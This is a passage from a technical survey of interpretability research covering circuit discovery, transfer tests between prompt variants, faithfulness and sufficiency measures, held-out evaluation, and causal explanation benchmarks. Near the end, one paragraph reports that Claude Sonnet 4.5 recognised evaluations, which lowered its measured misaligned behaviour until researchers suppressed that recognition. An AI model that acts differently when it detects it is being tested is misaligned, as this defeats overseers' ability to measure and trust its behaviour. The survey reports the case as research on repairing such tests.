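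| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (136 pairs)** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth object.

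Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. In sequence completion, every pair transferred in both directions. A transfer in only one direction is ambiguous. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, as a method for adding three numbers might include a method for adding two, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but overlap. The seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms within a task.

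### Grouping prompts before discovery

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and then running an existing discovery method on each group. Their grouping step resembles the clustering of heatmaps for image classifiers, but uses edges instead of pixels.

1. Score every edge for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, ignoring signs.
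3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster and test it on held-out prompts of every kind.

When the data mixed tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method formed four clusters for indirect object identification and three for sequence completion, and each cluster's circuit was faithful almost only to its own task. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks, like the circuit from the deliberate mixture.

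Results within a task were more modest. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, between 87 and 100 per cent of prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. But the clusters yielded circuits that clearly worked on different variants for only four of the seven pairs, versus two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of clusters themselves, because the algorithm's automatic choice produced too many.

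The method can therefore separate very different mechanisms but cannot reliably detect subtle differences. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses. They do not say how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which an explainer for unseen inputs would have to do.

### Different circuits can do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can reuse a mechanism across groups of prompts even when researchers find a different circuit for each group. In the paper's copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The rule stays the same, but each of four conditions draws its words from a different frequency band, from rare to common in the model's training data. A fifth condition mixes the bands in proportion to the words' natural frequency.

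They extracted circuits with ACDC, which disables each edge and removes it if the output barely changes. They ran three separate extractions for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. The models have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

To test whether the differences mattered, they took the edges found in all five conditions as a core and added the edges found only for one band, $b$. Write $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ for the resulting gain in accuracy on band $b'$, and $B$ for the number of conditions. *Transfer efficiency* compares the average gain on the other conditions with the gain on band $b$ itself:

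$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

In Pythia-410m, such edges raised accuracy by 0.450 on their own band and by 0.434 on the others, an efficiency of 96 per cent. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.024.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
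| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits extracted for different bands differ barely more than circuits extracted repeatedly for the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three extractions for the same band, yet the circuits performed equally well on one another's test data. This is likely because the model has several routes to the same answer. ACDC needs to keep only one, and small differences between samples of prompts can determine which.

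This also explains why keeping only the edges common to every circuit can fail. If two routes can do the same job and different extractions find different ones, both are discarded. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the edges found in all five and the full circuit.

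To check whether their method could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two known ones. They trained ten small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model has to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. When the same circuit analysis was applied to these six, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of one rule, and transfer efficiency fell to about −6 per cent. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

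A smaller replication tested subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" after a misleading noun. Transfer efficiencies were 94 to 99 per cent across word frequencies, though one of the five models had a small but statistically reliable advantage on the word-frequency band used for extraction.

Several results limit the conclusion. The copying circuits also had a small advantage on their own band, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, in all five models. This advantage disappeared when the researchers disabled edges by setting them to zero, which they take as a sign that it came from the original way of disabling edges. However, zeroing reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, leaving little room for any advantage to appear. Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on more common words,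 while circuits from more common words reached only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. On subject–verb agreement, the pattern reversed in four of five models.

A separate test swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The results show that these models store answers in a common format across prompts, but are weaker evidence that they compute the answers in the same way.

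Finally, each edge in the circuits counts as one unit across all token positions. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions or for different features, and the transfer test wouldn't detect the difference. Haklay and colleagues found the same kind of loss of detail when they summed scores over positions.

### Overlap and transfer measure different things

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* says that one task can involve several mechanisms. This is compatible with the claim in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many circuits can implement the same mechanism. Overlap measures which parts two circuits share, and transfer measures whether one circuit can perform the other's function.

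| Comparison | Overlap of edges | Result of the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in different bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | Efficiency of 97% |
| Variants that transferred in both directions | 0.54 (median) | Success |
| Variants that transferred in one direction | 0.55 (median) | Partial success |
| Variants that transferred in neither direction | 0.45 (median) | Failure |
| Copying and the memorised table | 0.21 | Efficiency of −6% |

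The copying circuits overlap less than the variants that failed in both directions, yet they transfer almost perfectly. This comparison is rough because the two groups differ in discovery method and circuit size, both of which affect overlap. But the variants, which come from a single study, also show that better transfer doesn't require more overlap, since those that transferred in only one direction overlapped as much as those that transferred in both.

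The experiments also differed in what they changed. Replacing common words with rare ones keeps the structure of a copying prompt the same. Asking for the eighth object instead of the first changes what the model has to find, so it isn't surprising that only this kind of change sometimes requires a different mechanism.

The papers also define failure differently. Rai and colleagues count any shortfall beyond sampling noise as a failure, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues treat a reliable difference of two or three percentage points as negligible. A much larger test set would reduce sampling noise, so a difference that small could count as a failure under the first rule. Anyone reporting a transfer test should therefore give the size of the shortfall as well as whether the transfer succeeded.

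Even perfect transfer doesn't prove that a circuit is a single mechanism. The whole model transfers to every prompt, and the circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding transferred to both tasks because it contained both mechanisms. Finding a separate circuit for each band avoids this problem, because a band's circuit needn't include parts used only in other bands. But if every band contained the same mixture of two mechanisms, every band's circuit would contain both and would still transfer.

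### Three kinds of variation

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three reasons why circuit discovery gives unstable results. The first is *resampling*, where a new sample of prompts from the same source gives a somewhat different circuit. They attribute part of this to the way EAP-IG gives equal weight to slopes at evenly spaced points between the two prompts, although the activation may not change evenly. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for three quarters of the way and then rises to 1. If the slope is 1 at the first three points and 5 at the last, EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change and gets 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change at that point, adds the results and gets 5.

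They prove that, when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches in the order that patching would, whereas EAP-IG may not. They also drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

The second source, variation between *single samples*, is mostly harmless. A circuit can be faithful on average but score very badly on some prompts. On one prompt, *unfaithfulness*, the distance of the faithfulness score from its ideal value of 1, was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. The cause is usually the denominator of the faithfulness score, which is the change in the whole model's output measure when the altered prompt is replaced with the original. If that change is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 11 and unfaithfulness is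 10, although the outputs differ by just 0.10. On a prompt where the changes are 0.80 and 0.60, the outputs differ by twice as much, but unfaithfulness is only 0.25. One extreme score is therefore poor evidence that a shared circuit has failed on that prompt.

Rephrasing a task is a serious problem because it can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that expressed one task in different templates, or sentence patterns. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap between their circuits. The circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues argue that because people can express a task in endlessly many ways, finding a complete circuit for it may be impossible, and nobody can reliably predict what changing a task circuit will do on an unseen template.

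They also tested whether training models with mostly zero weights would make the templates share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose, but for one of the two tasks, overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount. Overlap may have risen simply because fewer parts were available to form circuits.

The pessimistic conclusion goes somewhat beyond this evidence. It rests mainly on overlap, and the copying experiments show that circuits with little overlap can do the same job. The failed transfers between variants support it better, as does one example in which a patch meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. But an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply that the number of circuits is also unlimited, since many templates in GPT-2 small shared two circuits.

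### Explaining families of prompts

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) draw a more practical conclusion from similar results. They find a circuit for each prompt, group the circuits, and explain each group through one representative, the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others in its group.

The ACC++ method is meant to explain why an attention head attends from one token to another. It needs one run of the model and no altered prompt.

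1. Split each token's list of numbers into the contributions of earlier components.
2. Split each contribution further along the directions to which the head responds.
3. Remove the pieces that contribute most to the head's attention, one at a time, until the attention falls below a threshold.
4. Call the removed pieces *signals*, and repeat the procedure for the heads that supplied them.

The result identifies both which components take part and what passes between them. Franco and colleagues applied the method to indirect object identification with two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for "Mary and John … John gave" and one for "John and Mary … John gave", and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters, which corresponded to the wording.

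The same attention head helps produce the answer in both of GPT-2's clusters, but it receives very different signals in each. When the recipient is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling method describes as the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient is the first name, that signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repetition and structure. A list of components would include this head as a recurring cause without showing that its inputs differ. The high reuse of whole components that Li and Subramani found could hide many cases like this.

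The multilingual model mGPT shows a similar pattern. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts clustered first by name order and then by language. The circuits shared many components but used partly different signals.

The labels deserve some caution because another language model wrote and judged them, and only 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether their label fits. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether one family's circuit works on another family, so some families' circuits may be different ways of doing the same computation.

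A family is still a better unit than a task when looking for a shared cause. A claim about a shared cause must include which prompts it covers, as in "This signal identifies the recipient when the recipient is the second name." Researchers can test the objection about unseen templates by leaving some wordings out of the discovery step and checking whether they fit an existing family. There is some reason to expect that they will in GPT-2, which has two families, and less reason in Pythia, which has many smaller ones.

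Some features may recur across prompts even when the rest of the circuit changes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features lead a model to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The circuits differed at the edges from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The circuits for reasoning had a less stable core than those for toxicity or sentiment.

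Differences between families may also help predict where a model fails. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores every edge on each part of a task and defines *stability* as the average rank correlation between the scores for two parts. In Gemma-2-2b, addition problems formed about five families, depending on how many digits each number had. Problems with the longer number first and problems with the longer number second belonged to different families, which suggests that the model did not treat addition as commutative. Accuracy on the two orders could differ by more than 20 per cent.

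The number of families depends heavily on the chosen threshold, though. At a correlation of 0.4, there was only one. Rank correlation also measures overlap, so it can't by itself distinguish two mechanisms from two ways of reaching the same result. The addition example is convincing because of the gap in accuracy.

### An order of work

Together, these results support doing the work in the following order.

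1. **Score each prompt separately.** Keep the individual scores, because an average can't be split into groups afterwards.
2. **Group the prompts by their scores.** Make random groups of the same sizes as a control, and set aside some wordings entirely.
3. **Find a circuit for each group.** Check that disabling it harms the behaviour more than disabling the circuit for an unrelated task does. Otherwise it may consist of parts that the model needs for everything.
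4. **Repeat the extraction on new samples of prompts.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three repetitions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of them select. This can be expensive, as their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, or ten hours each.
5. **Test every circuit on every group and on the wordings set aside.** Keep only the selected edges during the test. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any selected component, which in Pythia-1.4b raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points. If two circuits transfer in both directions, one explanation may cover both groups. If neither transfers, the groups need separate explanations, however many components their circuits share.

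## Judging whether an explanation carries over to new inputs

A circuit that still works on wordings held out from the search for it has passed a harder test than one that works only on the prompts used in that search. Rules about words, concepts learned by training and amortised explainers need the same kind of test. To judge an explanation, one can write down what it claims, test the claim on held-out inputs and compare the result with controls. It also helps to know how well the method performs in cases where the true causes are known.

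### Writing down the claim

A testable claim specifies the inputs it covers, the intervention and the output measure. "The classifier relies on the word 'bad'" specifies none of these. A better version is "In at least 90 per cent of film reviews that contain 'bad' but no negation, deleting 'bad' raises the probability of a favourable rating by 0.2 or more." Readers can then tell whether a given review counts for or against the claim.

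*What is causal about causal models and representations?* uses a dialogue to show why the intervention has to be fixed in advance. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too, and Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. When Omar tries again and A stays the same, she declares her prediction confirmed. Her prediction could never have failed, because she would reject any intervention that changed A. An investigator makes the same mistake if they dismiss every unsuccessful deletion of "bad" because it left an ungrammatical sentence.

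### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

- **Association** comes from watching the model run. For example, a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with over 97 per cent accuracy.
- **Intervention** means changing something and measuring the effect. When researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.
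- **Counterfactual** evidence concerns one particular run, and what the output would have been if one part had been different and the rest of the circumstances the same.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, the probe shows that parts of speech can be read from BERT's activations, but not that BERT uses this information.

Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching doesn't reach the third level, because it lacks a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. Their objection seems too strict for claims about a network's own components. In Karimi's account, a deterministic network is itself a causal model, and the input fixes everything outside it. Rerunning the same input with one activation changed then gives the counterfactual answer directly. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which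 activations an intervention on honesty should change.

The evidence must also be able to settle the question. Joshi and colleagues call the quantity that would answer it the *estimand*, and the estimand is *identifiable* if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them can't distinguish them, but a magnet can. Likewise, the effect of the switch $g$ in the three-bit model isn't identifiable from data in which $a$ always equals $b$, however many inputs there are.

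A slope or deletion effect measures a model's sensitivity to a feature on one input, and it depends on the baseline. A common mistake is to conclude from it that the feature has a global causal role. Joshi and colleagues advise supporting such a general claim by specifying a set of interventions, averaging their effects over a stated distribution of inputs, and checking that the result holds under other baselines. This is still too weak to establish a shared cause, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. It is better to report the proportion of inputs on which the predicted effect occurred.

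In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined how closely 50 papers on model internals keep to the three levels. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, took 186 claims from them and compared the level of each claim's method with the level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than their evidence. Papers often used a patching experiment to support a claim about "the circuit", a phrase that suggests there is only one.

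The figure is rough. The coding treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and the figure drops to 47.0 per cent if some conventional phrases count as harmless. Joshi and colleagues regard 47 to 54 per cent as the robust range. But when seven language models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, and their agreement about the wording fell short of the threshold set beforehand. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because the study scored "encodes" as a counterfactual claim while the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational one. A probing result worded this way would therefore count as overstated in the study and still pass the checklist. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

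### Testing on held-out inputs

Suppose the claim about "bad" succeeds on 188 of 200 held-out reviews, which is 94 per cent. The Wilson interval is a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 89.8 to 96.5 per cent. Its lower end is just below the claimed minimum of 90 per cent, so this test does not establish the claim.

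An explanation that holds on every tested input may still fail on others. If it fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no failures in 300 therefore puts the failure rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A shortcut that affects three images in a thousand could easily be missed, since a sample of 300 would contain no affected images 41 per cent of the time.

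These calculations assume that nobody used the test inputs to choose the explanation. If twenty candidate explanations are each right on 90 per cent of inputs and make independent errors, the highest score among them on a test of 200 inputs will average about 94 per cent. Anyone who compares candidates this way needs a second held-out set to measure the accuracy of the one they choose.

The calculations also apply only to the distribution that the inputs came from. Suppose the 200 reviews use ten templates with 20 reviews each, and all 12 failures come from one template. A user who will see only these ten templates, equally often, can rely on the 94 per cent success rate. For a new template, the relevant result is that the explanation worked on nine templates out of ten, which gives a Wilson interval of 60 to 98 per cent. Testing more reviews from the same ten templates wouldn't narrow that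 interval.

A random split hides this problem because it puts every template in both the building set and the test set. Investigators should therefore also hold out whole groups, chosen to match the claim. An explanation said to hold for any wording should be tested on unseen templates, and one said to hold for any publication on reviews from an unseen source. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied did well on held-out posts but poorly on web pages. Testing circuits on other variants of a task has revealed some failures of this kind, but comparing random halves of one dataset, as Generalizability@K does, can't.

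Sometimes one can calculate how an effect will change in a new setting. *Transportability* is the part of causal inference that studies when this is justified. In the toy film-review classifier, deleting "bad" lowers the score by 0.30 after "not" and raises it by 0.40 otherwise. If "not" comes first in 1 per cent of the reviews tested, deletion raises the score by 0.39 on average. If the new source has "not" in 30 per cent of reviews, the same two effects give

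$$0.70\times 0.40-0.30\times 0.30=0.19$$

This correction requires that the two effects are the same in both places and that somebody has recorded them separately. An investigator who kept only the average of 0.39 couldn't make it. A few reviews from the new source would show whether the effects are the same there.

### Comparing with controls

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random explanation would succeed. Suppose ten words chosen by an explainer preserve a classifier's prediction for 94 per cent of reviews. If ten random words preserve it for 80 per cent, most of the score comes from how easy the test is. Comparing the explanation with random ones of the same size shows whether any selection of that size would do as well. The random explanations should also contain similar kinds of words to the real ones, because random words are mostly words like "the"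 and "of", which almost any explainer would beat.

A second control gives each input the explanation of another input with the same prediction. If these swapped explanations work just as well, the explainer isn't responding to the details of each input, which is a fault if it claims to pick out different causes in different reviews. An explanation that names a fixed shared cause should still work after the swap, so it is more useful to test it on inputs outside the claim's scope, where it should fail. Explanations can also still work after the swap if the explainer leaks the answer through its choice of features. Detecting this leak requires a separate test such as EVAL-X.

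Neither control would expose an explainer that highlights the brightest object in every picture, whatever the model does. Such an explainer can be detected by replacing the target model's weights with random numbers and explaining the same inputs again. If the explanations hardly change, they describe the inputs or the method rather than anything the model learned. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which saliency maps, which show the pixels that the output is most sensitive to, stayed stable in this test. They also cite evidence that automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can score highly on random structure. An explanation that changes with the weights depends on the model in some way, but it may still be wrong.

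### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of how well explanations match a model's predictions. Here $e(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and $x'$ is another input drawn from the population of interest.

$$\text{Consistency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr]$$

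$$\text{Sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\bigr]$$

Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is measured on the other photographs that received this explanation, while sufficiency is measured on every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

The three-bit model shows why the difference matters. An explainer that includes only the selected bit gives the explanation "$a=1$" when $g=0$ and $a=1$. Every input with that explanation has an output of 1, so the explanation's consistency is 1. But $a$ is 1 on four inputs, and on one of them the switch selects $b=0$, so the sufficiency is only 0.75. Including the switch in the explanation raises the sufficiency to 1. Consistency can also exceed sufficiency when explanations leak the answer. In the example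 where an explainer showed the first pixel for class A and the second for class B, the consistency is 1, but the sufficiency is 0.5 if the classes are equally common.

Consistency is a weak requirement, because an explanation that only repeated the predicted class would meet it. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant. Sufficiency is stricter, but we can calculate it only if we can check whether an explanation is true of another input. We can't check this for a list of SHAP scores, because it doesn't specify which other inputs it covers. *DISCRET* (2024), which applies both measures to explanations of treatment effects, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

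Neither measure involves an intervention, so both give evidence only of association unless the features vary independently in the population. As in Janzing's example, a feature the model ignores can get a perfect score if it always occurs with one the model uses.

To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of $n$ inputs. For each one, they find the others that share its explanation, or that its explanation is true of, and calculate the fraction with the same prediction. An explanation that applies to no other input in the sample counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

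$$\frac{4}{n}+\Bigl(\sum_{\pi}p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that receive explanation $\pi$. For sufficiency, $q(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that $\pi$ is true of, and for consistency it equals $p(\pi)$. With 400 inputs and four equally common explanations, the bound for consistency is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most 0.1. With 1,000 equally common explanations it is 0.46, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

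If every input gets a different explanation, no finite sample is large enough to judge whether the explanations carry over to new inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, even though one scores 1 on both measures and the other scores 0.5. This is a practical reason to prefer short, shared rules. In the three-bit model, the rule "$g$ and the selected bit" produces four distinct explanations, while the more complicated rule, which names $a$ and $b$ when they agree, produces six. Both have perfect sufficiency, but checking the first takes fewer inputs.

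One test of the estimates used a linear classifier of film reviews. One explainer always highlighted the first word of each sentence, so it served as a near-random control.

| Explainer | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors, a method that searches for rules | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
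| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An explanation that highlights every word in a review has a true score of 1 on both measures, but its estimated score is zero because no two reviews are the same. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that it never recurs. SHAP had the same problem on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. Rounding its scores to one decimal place raised its estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95.

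The results also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult records into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other. They advise against using an explainer on a new population without first measuring it there.

### Generalisation bounds

Some explainers fit a simple formula around each input, using the same sample of data for every formula. Like any model fitted to data, these formulas can fit the sample too closely. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) asked how well such explanations work on inputs outside the sample.

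Write $g_{x'}$ for the formula fitted around $x'$. The usual test checks it on artificial points near $x'$. Li and colleagues reverse this by taking a real input $x$ and asking how well the formulas of its neighbours predict the target model's output there. They call the average squared error *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity*, or MNF, and lower is better:

$$\text{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\text{ near }x}\bigl[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr]$$

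The advantage is that $x$ always comes from the real data, so the test doesn't reward formulas for matching the model's behaviour on implausible inputs. With high probability over the draw of a sample $S$ of $m$ inputs,

$$\text{MNF on new inputs}\;\le\;\text{MNF on the sample}+O\bigl(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}_S\ln m\bigr)$$

The quantity $\mathcal{R}_S$ measures how easily formulas of the chosen type can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt m$ if they are completely separate.

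In a simple setting, $\rho_S$ is $1/\sqrt s$ when each neighbourhood covers a share $s$ of the data. With 10,000 inputs, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the product $\rho_S\mathcal{R}_S$ is about 0.01 if every neighbourhood covers all the data and about 0.06 if each covers 2.5 per cent. If the neighbourhoods don't overlap, the product is about 1, and more data doesn't reduce it.

An explanation fitted to many inputs is more likely to hold on new ones, and the extreme case is a single formula for the whole dataset. Such an explanation also fits less well, because a simple formula may not describe the model well over a wide neighbourhood of inputs. Li and colleagues saw this trade-off on several regression datasets. They fitted explanations to half of the test data and tested them on the other half. The error was higher on the second half, but in most cases wider neighbourhoods made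 this gap smaller.

The theorem bounds only the average error, so it guarantees nothing about any particular input. It assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution and that the target model and neighbourhoods were fixed using separate data. For images and other high-dimensional data, the neighbourhoods used in practice hardly overlap, so the bound becomes trivial. Testing a given explanation directly on a few hundred held-out inputs is usually more informative. The theorem is more useful for choosing an explainer, since it shows the risk of fitting each explanation to a handful of inputs.

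### Cases where the causes are known

Karimi treats the true causal model as the ground truth for an explanation, but that model is seldom available. Benchmark designers avoid needing it by producing pairs of inputs that differ in a known way. They use the target model's outputs on each pair to measure the true effect of that difference, then compare it with the effect that an explanation method predicted.

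Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, did this with the human-edited restaurant reviews later used to train causal proxy models. In a simplified version of one edit, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", and the rating rises from four stars to five. Most of the methods they tested couldn't beat a simple baseline that looks for another review with the desired ratings for food, service, noise and ambiance, and uses the model's output on that review.

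*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with an explicit causal model. Its three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about violence at work.

1. Draw values for concepts such as gender, education and work experience from a causal graph with random noise. In this graph, gender affects education.
2. Have the language model GPT-4o write a personal statement from these values, an invented persona and a template. The settings make it write the same text whenever it gets the same material.
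3. Change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same persona and template.
4. Run the target model on both statements. The difference between its outputs is the true effect.

Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods on five target models. The error distance combines three measures of how far the predicted effect is from the true one. *Order-faithfulness* is how often a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect on an output, taking direction into account, and guessing would be right about half the time.

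| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Having a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
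| Erasing the concept with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching means comparing the model's output on a text with its output on a similar text that already has the new value of the concept. LEACE is harder to compare with the other methods because Toker and colleagues used it only on the symptom descriptions and only with open models.

On CEBaB, unlike LIBERTy, rewriting by a language model had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people wrote CEBaB's true answers by editing text, which language models imitate well. Other differences probably contributed to the reversal. In LIBERTy, the matched texts come from the same generator as the true answers, an advantage that matching may not have on real documents. The intervention is also different. Changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can also change the applicant's education, whereas an auditor may want to know what happens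 if only the stated gender changes. LIBERTy's ranking of the methods might not hold for that narrower change.

Even the best method made mistakes that would matter in practice. When GPT-4o judged the applications, the three concepts with the largest average effects were work experience, education and race. The fine-tuned matching method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor who relied on that list would have missed the effect of race.

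These benchmarks test claims about concepts in a text. For a claim about a model's internal steps, the expected answer can come from the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that one hidden unit stores the sum of the first two. If that is right, copying the unit's value from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 3, 5 changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. If the unit stored the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the expected output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and it can be low even in a network that gets every ordinary sum right.

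Researchers can test a discovery method, rather than a single hypothesis, by training a small model to contain a known mechanism and checking whether the method finds it. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with copying and a memorised table. A method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

### Whether success on a task is enough

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. A proxy task is good if success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards that goal.

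The team's main example of success involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, partly because it had got better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This repaired the tests at least partly, even though the researchers did not have a complete account of how the model recognises them.

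One team's work on sparse autoencoders is a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved scores such as reconstruction error, but found it hard to say what those scores meant. It learned more from testing concrete predictions. For example, it tested whether a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and found that this was mostly false.

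Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They too cite the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data, which they think was predictable because the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise.

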